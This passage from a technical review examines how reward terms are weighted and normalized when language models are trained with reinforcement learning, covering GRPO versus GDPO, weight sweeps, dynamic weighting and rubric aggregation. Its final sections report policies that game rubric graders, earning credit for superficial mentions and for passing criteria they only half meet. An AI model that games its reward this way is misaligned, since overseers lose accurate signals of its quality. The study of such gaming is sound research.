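Some documented causes of failed prediction matter more than others when comparing weightings. A mismatch between a reward model and the policy affects every weighting that includes that reward model, so it may spoil all the runs without changing which weighting is best. The mix of prompts also stays the same across weightings, though it can determine whether a weight has the intended effect. Instability is a greater concern because it can depend on the weights themselves. In *SAVeR²* (2026), a composite safety reward led to unstable training and lower final scores when one term had four times the weight of the others, a problem that ranking stored outputs would not reveal.

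The plateau that Malik and colleagues found probably matters most, because developers usually compare weightings that all rank most outputs sensibly. In that range, scores on stored outputs did not predict how the trained model would turn out. Stored outputs are much more useful for ruling weightings out. If a weighting ranks a known fault above good answers, or scores the two almost the same, developers have a specific reason to expect trouble, and the over-refusal case shows how much harm a missed warning can do. To choose among the weightings that pass, developers have to train models.

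## Training runs that vary the weights

A weight sweep trains the same starting model several times on the same data, changing only the reward weights. The three sweeps described here use models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. In one, a fourfold change in the weight on answer length moved average accuracy by half a point, while a change of the same size in another moved accuracy by five points.

### Normalizing each term before adding

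*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, begins with a problem in GRPO, which adds the reward terms before normalizing the totals. Suppose a model writes two outputs for a prompt, and each output scores 0 or 1 on each of two equally weighted terms. If the outputs total 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second output satisfies both terms and totals 2, the advantages stay the same, because the gap and the standard deviation both double.

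GDPO normalizes each term within the group first, then applies the weights and adds:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

| Totals of the two outputs | Terms on which they differ | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | One | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | One | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | Both | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |

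These figures use the sample standard deviation. Using the population standard deviation would turn each 0.71 into 1 and each 1.41 into 2. A second normalization across the batch of prompts then sets the overall size of the update and preserves the differences between prompts.

With two outputs and equal weights, the better output gets the higher advantage under either method, and GDPO only changes how much the prompt counts relative to other prompts. In larger groups, GDPO also changes the balance between terms. Suppose half of a group's 16 outputs are correct and one output is over a length limit. With equal weights, GRPO penalizes going over the limit as much as a wrong answer. GDPO penalizes it about twice as much as a wrong answer, because the length term has a standard deviation of only 0.24, against 0.5 for correctness. The rarer a fault is within a group, the more GDPO magnifies its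 penalty, so the same nominal weight can have a different effect under each method.

Liu and colleagues repeated their tool-calling experiments the most, training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters five times with each method to call software functions in a required format. Average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 76.3% and 80.7%, respectively. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which reached 29.3% accuracy but produced no correctly formatted outputs. This is probably because the correctness score runs from −3 to 3 and the format score only from 0 to 1. When a group's outputs tie on correctness, their rewards differ only by the small differences in format score, which are no longer scaled up without the division.

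### A length weight with little effect

For the weight sweep, the team trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, on 40,000 competition mathematics problems for 500 steps, with 16 outputs per problem. A correct answer scored 1, and staying within 4,000 tokens scored another 1. They held the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1.0 to 0.25. Before this training, the model answered 55.4% of AIME 2024 questions correctly, and 85.6% of its answers exceeded the token limit.

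| Length weight | Accuracy, GRPO | Too long, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the length weight had almost no effect on violations. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and the team sampled 16 answers to each, so the first three figures for GDPO correspond to about one, seven and four answers out of 480. Violations clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25, and even then were far below the starting 85.6%.

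Liu and colleagues say this happens because writing a shorter answer is much easier than solving a harder problem, so the model learns brevity first whatever the weights. In their training curves for a smaller model, the length reward was nearly perfect within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped and then recovered. Group normalization adds to the effect, because when all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong, GRPO's update depends only on length.

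Ranking stored outputs by total reward would have predicted part of this result. With a length weight $w$ between 0 and 1, a long wrong answer totals 0, a short wrong answer $w$, a long correct answer 1 and a short correct answer $1+w$. The order is the same at weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the middle two answers tie at 1.0. From this ranking, a developer would have correctly expected little difference between 0.5 and 0.75 but would have missed the rise at 0.25. For a GDPO run, the ranking has to use the normalized terms. With those terms, a short wrong answer in the group of 16 described above scores higher than a long correct one when the length weight exceeds about 0.48.

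### Paying for length only when the answer is right

The team then changed the reward itself so that a short answer received the length reward only if it was also correct. A short wrong answer received nothing, and a group of wrong answers produced no update. In general, a conditioned term gives a reward only when another term reaches a threshold.

| Length weight | Accuracy, GRPO | Too long, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long, GDPO |
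|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

At equal weights under GDPO, conditioning raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over 4,000 tokens from 0.2% to 12.3%. This change of rule affected length violations far more than any change of weight did under the original rule. Whether it is an improvement depends on how much long answers matter to the developer, and a developer with a firm length limit would reject it.

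Liu and colleagues conclude that weights act more predictably once the length reward depends on correctness. That is a fair description of GRPO, where violations rise each time the weight is lowered. Under GDPO, however, nearly all of the increase comes between weights of 1.0 and 0.75, and lowering the weight further to 0.25 adds less than one point. They report one result per setting for this sweep, so some of the jump may be chance. A ranking test would not have predicted the jump, because the four possible outcomes rank the same at every positive weight.

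Comparing the two methods at equal weights is not quite fair, because GDPO magnifies rare violations. GDPO still does better at similar violation rates. With about 32% of answers too long, it reaches 56.0% to 57.7% accuracy, while GRPO reaches 53.3% with 29.2% too long and 55.5% with 38.3% too long. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because each accuracy figure comes from 480 sampled answers and has a standard error of up to 2.3 points, before counting any variation between training runs.

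The GRPO runs also depart from the theory of an exactly optimized reward. A bonus for short correct answers can never have a negative covariance with correctness within a prompt, so raising its weight should never lower accuracy at the optimum. Yet average accuracy over the paper's five mathematics benchmarks fell each time the weight was raised, from 70.6% at a weight of 0.25 to 68.3% at 1.0. Group normalization may be part of the reason. On a prompt where half the answers are correct and half of those are short, the advantage of a long correct answer falls from +0.77 at a weight of 0.25 to +0.30 at 1.0. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, learning to answer easy problems briefly may also shorten its answers to hard ones that need longer reasoning.

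Average accuracy is a poor indicator of the failure rate here. With the conditioned reward under GDPO, lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.25 changed average accuracy over the five benchmarks from 70.4% to 71.2%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 4.9% to 13.8%.

Another experiment added a third term to a reward for writing code. The first two terms were the share of tests passed and a length bonus for programs that passed every test. The third gave 1 for a program that compiled and ran without errors.

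| Benchmark (GDPO) | Tests passed, two terms | Tests passed, three terms | Programs with errors, two terms | Programs with errors, three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 68.3% | 67.8% | 23.5% | 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 65.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 71.2% | 69.4% | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| Taco | 48.4% | 45.1% | 36.2% | 28.0% |

Adding an error term with a weight of 1 clearly reduced errors on all four benchmarks. It also lowered the main score, the share of tests passed, by an amount that varied between benchmarks and was only 0.2 points on CodeContests.

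### A sweep that changed accuracy as well as length

Li and colleagues did three training runs per setting in their sweep. After two stages of imitation learning, they trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer questions about videos. The reward has a format term, a task term and a length term. The length term is 1 up to 1,596 tokens, then falls linearly to 0 at 4,096 tokens.

The test was Charades-TimeLens, a set of short videos in which the model must find when an event happens. An answer counts as accurate if the predicted and annotated intervals overlap for at least half of the total time they cover together.

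| Weights: format, task, length | Accuracy | Average output, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 42.1% | 1,180 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 42.9% | 931 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 40.6% | 846 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 37.8% | 468 |

Raising the length weight from 1 to 4 halved the output length and lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. This loss is much larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 0.3 points for the two settings where the team measured it. The run without a length term produced longer outputs and was slightly less accurate than the run with a length weight of 1, so a mild length reward seems to have done no harm and may have helped.

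Li and colleagues describe the four rows as a sweep of a single ratio, length weight to task weight, but the third row also changes the ratio of format weight to task weight. Setting all weights to 1 is equivalent to doubling the format and length weights in the 1, 2, 1 setting, so either change could explain the lower accuracy. The equal-weight model was also less accurate than the 1, 2, 1 model on the team's three other benchmarks, by 2 to 3 points on most measures. Its outputs were shorter on Charades but slightly longer on those three benchmarks, so this increase in the length ratio may not shorten answers in general.

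The sweep also shows how re-scoring stored outputs can mislead. Before reinforcement learning, the model's outputs on Charades averaged 1,174 tokens, well under the length at which the length reward begins to fall. Most of them probably earned the full length reward, so re-scoring them would have suggested that the length weight hardly mattered. During training on a mixture of tasks, outputs averaged roughly 2,500 to 3,100 tokens, long enough for many to be penalized. The model then wrote shorter answers on Charades too, although the reward did not favor shorter answers there. The stored prompts need to match the training prompts, and even then the length weight can have a large effect on other prompts.

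### Six terms with modest changes in weight

*MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a system for writing medical case reports about rare or unusual illnesses. One model plans the report and searches the literature, and later stages write and edit it. Chu, Shen and colleagues trained the planner, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, on a reward with six terms, each between 0 and 1. Every run started from the same checkpoint and used the same data and training budget.

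Their default profile gives a weight of 0.20 each to finding the source article, supporting claims with evidence, covering the patient's facts and a general quality score, and 0.10 each to valid tool calls and image placement. They chose lower weights for the last two because such terms tend to reach their maximum early. The retrieval-heavy profile raises the article and evidence terms to 0.30 each and lowers coverage and quality to 0.10 each. The quality-and-image profile gives 0.30 each to quality and image placement and 0.10 to each of the other four terms.

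| Weights | Average | Report quality | Facts covered | Novelty recognized | Images placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 71.68 | 67.23 | 86.30 | 59.08 | 74.12 |
| Equal | 70.93 | 66.47 | 85.08 | 58.21 | 73.95 |
| Retrieval-heavy | 70.95 | 66.48 | 84.79 | 60.02 | 72.49 |
| Quality and image | 70.65 | 66.86 | 83.25 | 57.85 | 74.63 |
| No source-article term | 69.83 | 65.37 | 84.26 | 55.78 | 73.91 |

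The averages of the first four profiles lie within 1.03 points of each other. Chu and colleagues report no repeat runs for this comparison, so the default's lead of 0.73 over the next-best profile is weak evidence that it is the best weighting. The individual measures vary more, mostly in the expected direction. The score for facts covered falls when its weight is lowered, and novelty recognition is highest when retrieval has the most weight. The average changes little because gains on one measure offset losses on another.

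Removing the source-article term had a larger effect than any reweighting that kept it. The term rewards the planner when its searches find the published article about the same patient, although the system hides the article's text from the planner. Removing the term lowered novelty recognition by 3.3 points, while halving its weight lowered it by only about a point. The planner evidently learned something from this term that it did not learn from the other five.

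Adding or removing reward terms also had large effects in a study of spatial reasoning about images. In *ProSR*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward for correct answers and a format term weighted 0.2, then added two penalties, each weighted 0.1. The first applies when the model gives the same answer to a blank image as to the real one, and grows as the patterns of uncertainty in the two lines of reasoning become more similar. The second applies when the model's uncertainty about its next word rises again towards the end of its reasoning.

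| Reward | Average accuracy, five benchmarks | Same answer with a blank image | Late rise in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format | 64.0% | 57.9% | 17.9% |
| With blank-image penalty | 67.1% | 43.8% | 10.8% |
| With late-rise penalty | 66.4% | 52.3% | 5.3% |
| With both | 69.3% | 33.8% | 0.2% |

Each penalty can change the total reward by at most 0.1, a tenth of the value of a correct answer, yet together they raised average accuracy by 5.3 points. Such small penalties can matter this much because they still give outputs different rewards when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. The falls in the last column are partly due to the penalty using the same measure of late uncertainty, so the accuracy gains are better evidence that the extra terms helped. The comparison does not show how weights of 0.05 or 0.2 would change the result.

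Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correctness and format, also raised the rate of late uncertainty from 0.4% of outputs, or about two of the 480 test examples, to 17.9%. Re-scoring the starting model's outputs would therefore have given almost no information about how to weight a penalty against late uncertainty.

### Why some weights matter more than others

Saturation explains part of the difference, since a term that no longer varies within a group has no influence. In the mathematics sweep, the length reward had only two values, and almost every output soon earned the higher one. In the video sweep, the length reward was graded and training outputs were still long enough to lose part of it, so a larger weight kept shortening them. The developer can check for saturation in the early part of a run by counting the groups in which each stored term varies, and can use a pilot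 run to see whether the variation lasts.

Difficulty affects how fast a term reaches that point, but it can be hard to guess which term will get there first. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on tool calling with GRPO and equal weights learned to choose the right function before it learned the format. The correctness reward rose sharply and levelled off around step 25 to 30, while the format reward was still near zero for much of that time and improved later. A developer who had assumed format was easy and lowered its weight would have slowed the term that was already behind.

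When reward terms overlap, different sets of weights can be more alike than they look. MedCaseAgent's quality score combines structure, evidence and coverage, and its image term also includes section coverage and valid citations. Shifting weight from coverage to quality therefore leaves some of that weight on coverage. The writing and editing stages may also repair a weak plan, which would hide some of the remaining difference.

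The range of weights also differs. In MedCaseAgent's profiles, no term's weight is more than three times another's. The video sweep varies the length term's weight from zero to twice that of the task term. If Li and colleagues had tried only length weights of 0 and 1, they would have reported a change of 0.8 points and might have called the system insensitive. The lowest length weight in the mathematics sweep was 0.25, the only setting where violations had begun to rise.

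Repeating runs is the simplest way to improve a future sweep, since it needs no new method. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, as in the video experiments, three runs per setting can detect a difference of about a point. If MedCaseAgent's runs varied by a similar amount, its 1.03-point range would suggest that the weights had a real effect, but the variation could easily be larger because a panel of language models judges part of the result. Measuring one fault separately also helps. In the mathematics sweep, the failure rate nearly tripled while average accuracy changed by less than a point.

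### Weights that change during training

Since terms level off at different times, several methods recompute the weights as training proceeds. SAW, or Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, uses each term's coefficient of variation, its standard deviation divided by its mean over the current batch:

$$w_k = \frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l/\mu_l}$$

The method gives more weight to a term whose rewards vary widely and less to a term on which most outputs already score well. If a term can be negative, the method first shifts its scores so that the lowest possible value is about zero. It can apply the weights to the raw rewards in GRPO or to the separately normalized terms in GDPO.

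The motivation is that noise in one reward term can hide a real difference in another. In an example from He and colleagues, one term has nearly reached its maximum and varies randomly by 0.03, while a second has just begun to reward one of four outputs, with a score of 0.04. The noise in the first term cancels the signal from the second, so the output that scored 0.04 gets an advantage of zero. GDPO normalizes each term separately, which can magnify such noise until it matters as much as a real difference.

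| Accuracy on tool calling | Fixed weights | SAW | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 32.55% | 33.53% | 0.98 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO | 33.82% | 34.02% | 0.20 |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 36.27% | 36.35% | 0.08 |
| 3 billion parameters, GDPO | 35.58% | 36.62% | 1.04 |

All four gains are positive, but two are tiny. Each figure is an average of four evaluation runs, which reduces noise in testing but not variation between training runs. The training curves support the mechanism somewhat better, since format improved sooner with SAW while correctness improved at about the same pace with or without it.

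This rule can give too little weight to a check for a rare fault. If the check returns 1 for a sound output and 0 for a faulty one, its coefficient of variation at a failure rate $p$ is $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. That is 0.33 at 10% failures and 0.10 at 1%. A correctness term with half the answers right has a coefficient of 1, so SAW would give it ten times the weight of the check once failures fall to 1%. The check's weight would rise if failures became common again, but the rule tends to relax the penalty when the fault is rare and most remaining cases are hard to find. The assumption that leftover variation is noise suits an inconsistent grader better than an exact test for a serious fault.

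He and colleagues let developers multiply the computed weights by priorities chosen beforehand. With equal priorities, the weights in the example above still favour correctness by ten to one. Restoring equal weights would take a priority of about ten on the check, and the priority needed would change with the failure rate. The rule also depends on where a score has its zero, so a developer who chooses an offset also changes the weight, in a way that is easy to miss. Adding 1 to every score of a preference model changes no advantage under fixed weights, but it raises the mean and so lowers the weight SAW assigns.

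Li and colleagues tested two other ways of changing the weights. The first adjusts only the length weight and keeps the ratio of the format weight to the task weight as the developer set it. After each update, the length weight rises if the average output is longer than a target and falls if it is shorter. A model trained with a target of 2,500 tokens scored 40.2% on Charades with 556 tokens per answer. With this method, the developer still has to choose a target length, but that is easier to state than a length weight.

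The second, their own method GRAB (Group-Relative Advantage Balancing), recalculates all the weights for each prompt using the variance-minimizing rule covered in the theory section. It reached 43.4% accuracy with 579 tokens, half a point more accurate and 38% shorter than the best fixed weighting. Across their main benchmarks, it beat that weighting on seven of nine accuracy measures and used 13% to 39% fewer tokens. This is the strongest result for changing weights among the methods here. The Charades figures come from three training runs each.

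It is less clear that the prompt-by-prompt adjustment causes the gain. On prompts where all three terms varied, GRAB's weights averaged 0.15 for format, 0.39 for task and 0.46 for length. None of the fixed weightings gave format so little weight relative to the task. A run with those averages as fixed weights would separate the benefit of adapting to each prompt from the benefit of a better overall balance. GRAB also cannot use weights chosen beforehand. When only two terms vary on a prompt, it always gives them equal weight, even if one is correctness and the other a minor point of style.

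CorrGRPO, the correction for correlated rewards in code-writing models, changes only the size of the update on each prompt. Developers who have chosen a balance between the rewards after re-scoring can therefore keep it, whereas SAW and GRAB would change it from the first update.

Stored outputs can still help test weights that change during training if the developer applies the same weighting rule when re-scoring. GRAB needs only the scores in one group, so stored outputs in groups of the right size give the weights it would use at the start of training. SAW's weights depend on batch averages, which can shift quickly. In the tool-calling runs, the correctness term's coefficient of variation had fallen close to zero by about step 20 to 35, so weights computed from outputs collected before training would be badly out of date within a few dozen updates.

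## Weights inside a rubric

A rubric score is already a weighted sum before it enters the composite reward. Each criterion has a weight inside the rubric, and the rubric as a whole has a weight against the other reward terms. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use what has become the usual formula. If $g_j$ is 1 when the grader marks criterion $j$ as met and 0 otherwise, and $v_j$ is the criterion's weight, then

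$$r_{\text{rubric}}(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j v_j\,g_j(x,y)}{\sum_j v_j}$$

Dividing the rubric score by the total weight makes scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. If the rubric has weight $w$ in the composite reward, meeting criterion $j$ adds $w\,v_j/\sum_i v_i$. With DEEPRUBRIC's weights of 0.5 for the rubric and 0.2 for format, meeting one of 20 equally weighted criteria would add 0.025, an eighth of the reward for correct format.

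### How extra criteria dilute a critical one

Because of this division, a criterion can lose influence while its own weight stays the same. Suppose a parent writes that a young baby has a fever. The critical criterion, with weight 3, is that the answer tells the parent to get urgent medical care. Four minor criteria, such as explaining how to take a temperature, have weight 1 each. Half of the stored answers meet each criterion, independently of the others. The table shows the effect of adding three more criteria with weight 1 each.

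| Rubric | Score lost by missing the critical criterion | Critical criterion's variance share |
|---|---|---|
| Original five criteria | 0.43 | 69% |
| Plus three that every answer meets | 0.30 | 69% |
| Plus three that half the answers meet, independently | 0.30 | 56% |
| Plus three restatements of one minor criterion | 0.30 | 32% |

Criteria that every answer meets shrink the differences between the answers' rubric scores by the same factor. If the rubric is the only reward, group normalization cancels this effect. If the reward also includes a preference score, the rubric now counts for 30% less relative to that score, and the developer would have to raise the rubric's weight from 1 to about 1.43 to compensate.

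The restatements distort the scores most. Together with the original, they make one minor point worth 4, so an answer that covers that point but omits the urgent advice outscores an otherwise equal answer that gives the advice but omits the point. Developers can find such cases by re-scoring stored answers without the suspected duplicates to see which rankings change.

A hard criterion also has less influence. If only one answer in ten meets the critical criterion, its share in the original rubric falls from 69% to 45%, and in a group where no answer meets it, its share is zero. Rescaling the grades within each group can restore some contrast, but *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) warns that normalization alone could give full credit to answers even when every answer in the group fails an essential criterion.

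### Importance weights

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In the weighted sum, they gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. To test the labels, they used HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 of its prompts, using the model-written criteria, and evaluated it on 1,000 others.

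| Criteria used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| All, with importance labels | 37.2% |
| All, without importance labels | 38.8% |
| Without pitfalls | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

Removing the labels raised the score by 1.6 points, but this may be due to chance because each setting has only one score. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score.

Yu, Xu and colleagues varied the weights at both levels in *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026). Their 8-billion-parameter model writes its own rubric for an instruction before answering. One reward term scores the answer against a reference rubric, and another scores it against the model's own. With the two terms weighted 5:3, 1:1 and 3:5, the average over three instruction-following benchmarks was 57.10, 57.13 and 57.88, a range they describe as within 1.3%.

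Even removing one of the terms changed the average little, probably because a good answer tends to satisfy both rubrics. The average was 56.81 with the reference rubric alone and 57.17 with the model's own rubric alone. The choice of term had more effect on the quality of the rubrics the model wrote. When another model used them to judge answers, its accuracy was 74.6% with rubrics from the model trained on the reference term alone and 68.1% with rubrics from the model trained on its own rubric alone.

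Within a rubric, Yu and colleagues give each hard rule, such as a required format, twice the weight of each softer principle, such as helpfulness. A rubric with three hard rules and six principles would therefore split its total weight equally between the two groups. In a separate test that weighted all criteria equally, accuracy fell from 65.6% to 64.7% on one benchmark and from 24.8% to 24.5% on another. These differences are too small to show that the 2:1 ratio is better.

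*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) reports a larger benefit. In its method, a language model judges which criterion matters more in every pair from a rubric, and these judgments are converted into weights. Compared with equal weights, this improved accuracy in predicting preferences by up to 5.79%. After reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval improved by 41% over the starting model, against 14% with equal weights. Pairwise comparisons for each prompt may produce better weights than a few broad classes, but they take more computation, since a rubric with 20 criteria has 190 pairs.

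### Pitfalls, overall grades and vetoes

Developers can subtract points when an answer contains a pitfall, or award points when it avoids one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) award points for avoidance and divide by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Others subtract points, divide by the sum of the positive weights alone and clip the result to between 0 and 1. Without clipping, the two scores differ only by a scale factor and a constant, so they rank the answers to a prompt identically. With clipping, once an answer's penalties cancel its points, another pitfall does not lower its score.

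The signs of the weights also need checking. One science rubric published by Gunjal and colleagues gives a weight of −1 to the requirement that an answer not make a certain mistaken assumption. An answer that avoids the mistake meets the requirement, so multiplying its "met" mark by −1 would penalize it. For the weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues phrased pitfalls positively and gave them a positive weight.

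Instead of adding up points, a developer can show the grader the whole rubric and ask for one grade. Gunjal and colleagues used a grade from 1 to 10 and found that this did better overall than their weighted sum, which they call potentially brittle. On the 1,000 HealthBench prompts, a model trained on these grades scored 35.9% when the grader had a rubric and 23.9% when it had only the prompt and the answer. Weights are harder to test this way because an overall grade has no separate parts. To change a criterion's importance, the developer has to call the grader again for every stored answer.

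#### Requiring several criteria together

To stop easy criteria from making up for a missed critical one, a developer can group criteria and give credit only if an answer meets the whole group:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k V_k \prod_{j \in I_k} q_j(x,y)}{\sum_k V_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is a group of criteria, $V_k$ is the sum of their weights, and $q_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ or avoids pitfall $j$. An answer that fails any one criterion therefore scores nothing for that group. If an answer meets each criterion independently with probability $p_j$, raising $p_i$ increases the expected score in proportion to the product of the other probabilities in the group. With three other criteria, that product is 0.73 if each probability is 0.9, and 0.027 if each is 0.3. So the policy gains little from meeting an easy criterion more often if it usually fails the others in the group.

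*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares these ways of combining medical criteria in training. In its own method, ProRubric, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups, rewrites each group as one description, and adds a failure clause that cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. The experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 300 steps, with three runs per reward. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each prompt. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model graded both.

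| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical weights tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, all required | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

The weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half, and the answers became four times as long. Tripling the weights of critical criteria did not help, even though the same run set the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero. Only 13.5% of criteria were critical, so if all criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have held only about 38% of the positive points after tripling. A much larger multiple might act more like a veto.

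Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A strict veto does not seem essential, because a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3, and the overall grade did as well as ProRubric. A rule that is too strict can also remove the training signal. When the whole checklist became one pass-or-fail description, all the answers within a group received the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled groups.

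None of these rewards restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level, and the results varied by subject. In science, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points. ProRubric recovered 7.5 of those points, while the overall grade and simple grouping each recovered at most 3.2. In writing, the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

A test on edited answers revealed problems with the weighted sum before any training. In 300 medical cases, naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Grouping the same criteria removed the gain from naming an item, but deleting the recommendation still lowered the score by only 0.8. Grouping therefore seems to have helped mainly by removing the reward for superficial mentions.

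*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found almost no benefit from changing the aggregation when the criteria and the grader's marks stayed fixed. Reweighting improved accuracy by 0.27 points at best. That study scored existing answers, so it does not rule out a larger effect on training.

### Grader error and criterion weights

Suppose a grader wrongly passes a fraction $a$ of the answers that fail criterion $j$ and wrongly fails a fraction $b$ of those that meet it. Meeting the criterion then raises the weighted mark by $v_j(1-a-b)$ on average, instead of $v_j$. This average understates the problem, because the policy can learn wording that misleads the grader.

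In the fever example, suppose a vague mention of medical care passes the critical criterion 40% of the time. At a weight of 3, the mention earns an average of 1.2 points before the division by total weight, which is more than a response earns for fully meeting a minor criterion. A weight of 9 would raise that average to 3.6. The weight multiplies the reward for real and false passes equally, so changing their ratio takes a better grader or a clearer criterion.

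*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies graders that return a continuous score, the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A criterion's effective coefficient is its weight multiplied by the gap between the average scores of answers that meet it and answers that don't. Dividing each criterion's score by its gap makes all the gaps equal, but it also magnifies the noise in criteria with small gaps. Equalizing the gaps using the true labels reduced the share of answer groups in the correct order from 75.3% to 70.3%.

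They instead limited every score to a range calculated from the current group, so one extreme score could not outweigh several moderate ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on writing prompts, using equal criterion weights and three runs per method. The model's WritingBench score rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with the raw grader scores, to 48.5 with the scores converted to probabilities, and to 52.2 with the limited range. Developers should therefore decide how to scale the scores before adjusting the weights.

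Fan and colleagues also found that the importance weights supplied with a dataset produced fewer correct orderings than equal weights in four of ten settings. This is weak evidence against importance weights, because they defined the correct order by how many criteria each answer meets, which favours equal weights.

#### Weighting safety rules by entropy

The spread of a rule's ratings may indicate how reliable they are. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten safety rules, such as avoiding stereotypes based on race or gender. For each rule, they calculated the entropy $H_k$ of its ratings, which is zero if every rating is the same and highest if all levels are equally common. They also measured how often the rule gave a higher rating to the answer that people preferred. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate, with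 correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 on two datasets. They therefore set the weights to

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{-H_l/\tau}}$$

with $\tau = 2$, so a rule whose entropy is higher by 1 gets about 61% of the weight. On the safety pairs of RewardBench, this weighting ranked answers more accurately than equal or random weights.

Entropy is only a rough substitute for grader error. A yes-or-no rule that half of all answers pass has the highest possible entropy, even if every mark is correct. A check that 99% of answers pass would get about 1.4 times as much weight. This is useful if the check detects a rare, serious fault, whereas SAW tends to reduce such a check's weight. But a broken rule that passes everything would get the highest weight of all, though it would have no influence on training. Li and colleagues also prove that fitting weights to preferences gives almost no weight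 to a rule that does not favour the better answer. That supports discounting uninformative rules, but those rules don't necessarily have high entropy.

### Policies that exploit rubric graders

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a policy earns credit through the grader's mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science prompts with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models checked the marks. Every 25 steps, the team calculated the share, by weight, of an answer's newly passed criteria that all three models rejected.

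With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Its training reward did not show this decline. There was one run per setting, but 14- and 32-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern.

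The most common mistake, in about a third of cases, was to pass a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. This is a problem for vetoes because grouping criteria creates compound requirements of this kind. In ProRubric, the grader gives one verdict for each group. Developers could instead have the grader mark each criterion separately and apply the veto in code, but then each added criterion is another chance to reject a good answer wrongly. If a grader wrongly fails 3% of met criteria, independently, an answer that meets all ten criteria in a group passes only 74% of the time.

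A stronger grader does not correct a rubric that omits important faults. After medical training with the stronger grader, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they did not. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria that reward including something held 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for correctness or for avoiding something held 8.6%. During training, the pass rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance caused the decline in quality, but they did not test whether different weights would prevent it. The ProRubric experiments suggest that how the marks are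 added up also contributes, at least in medicine.

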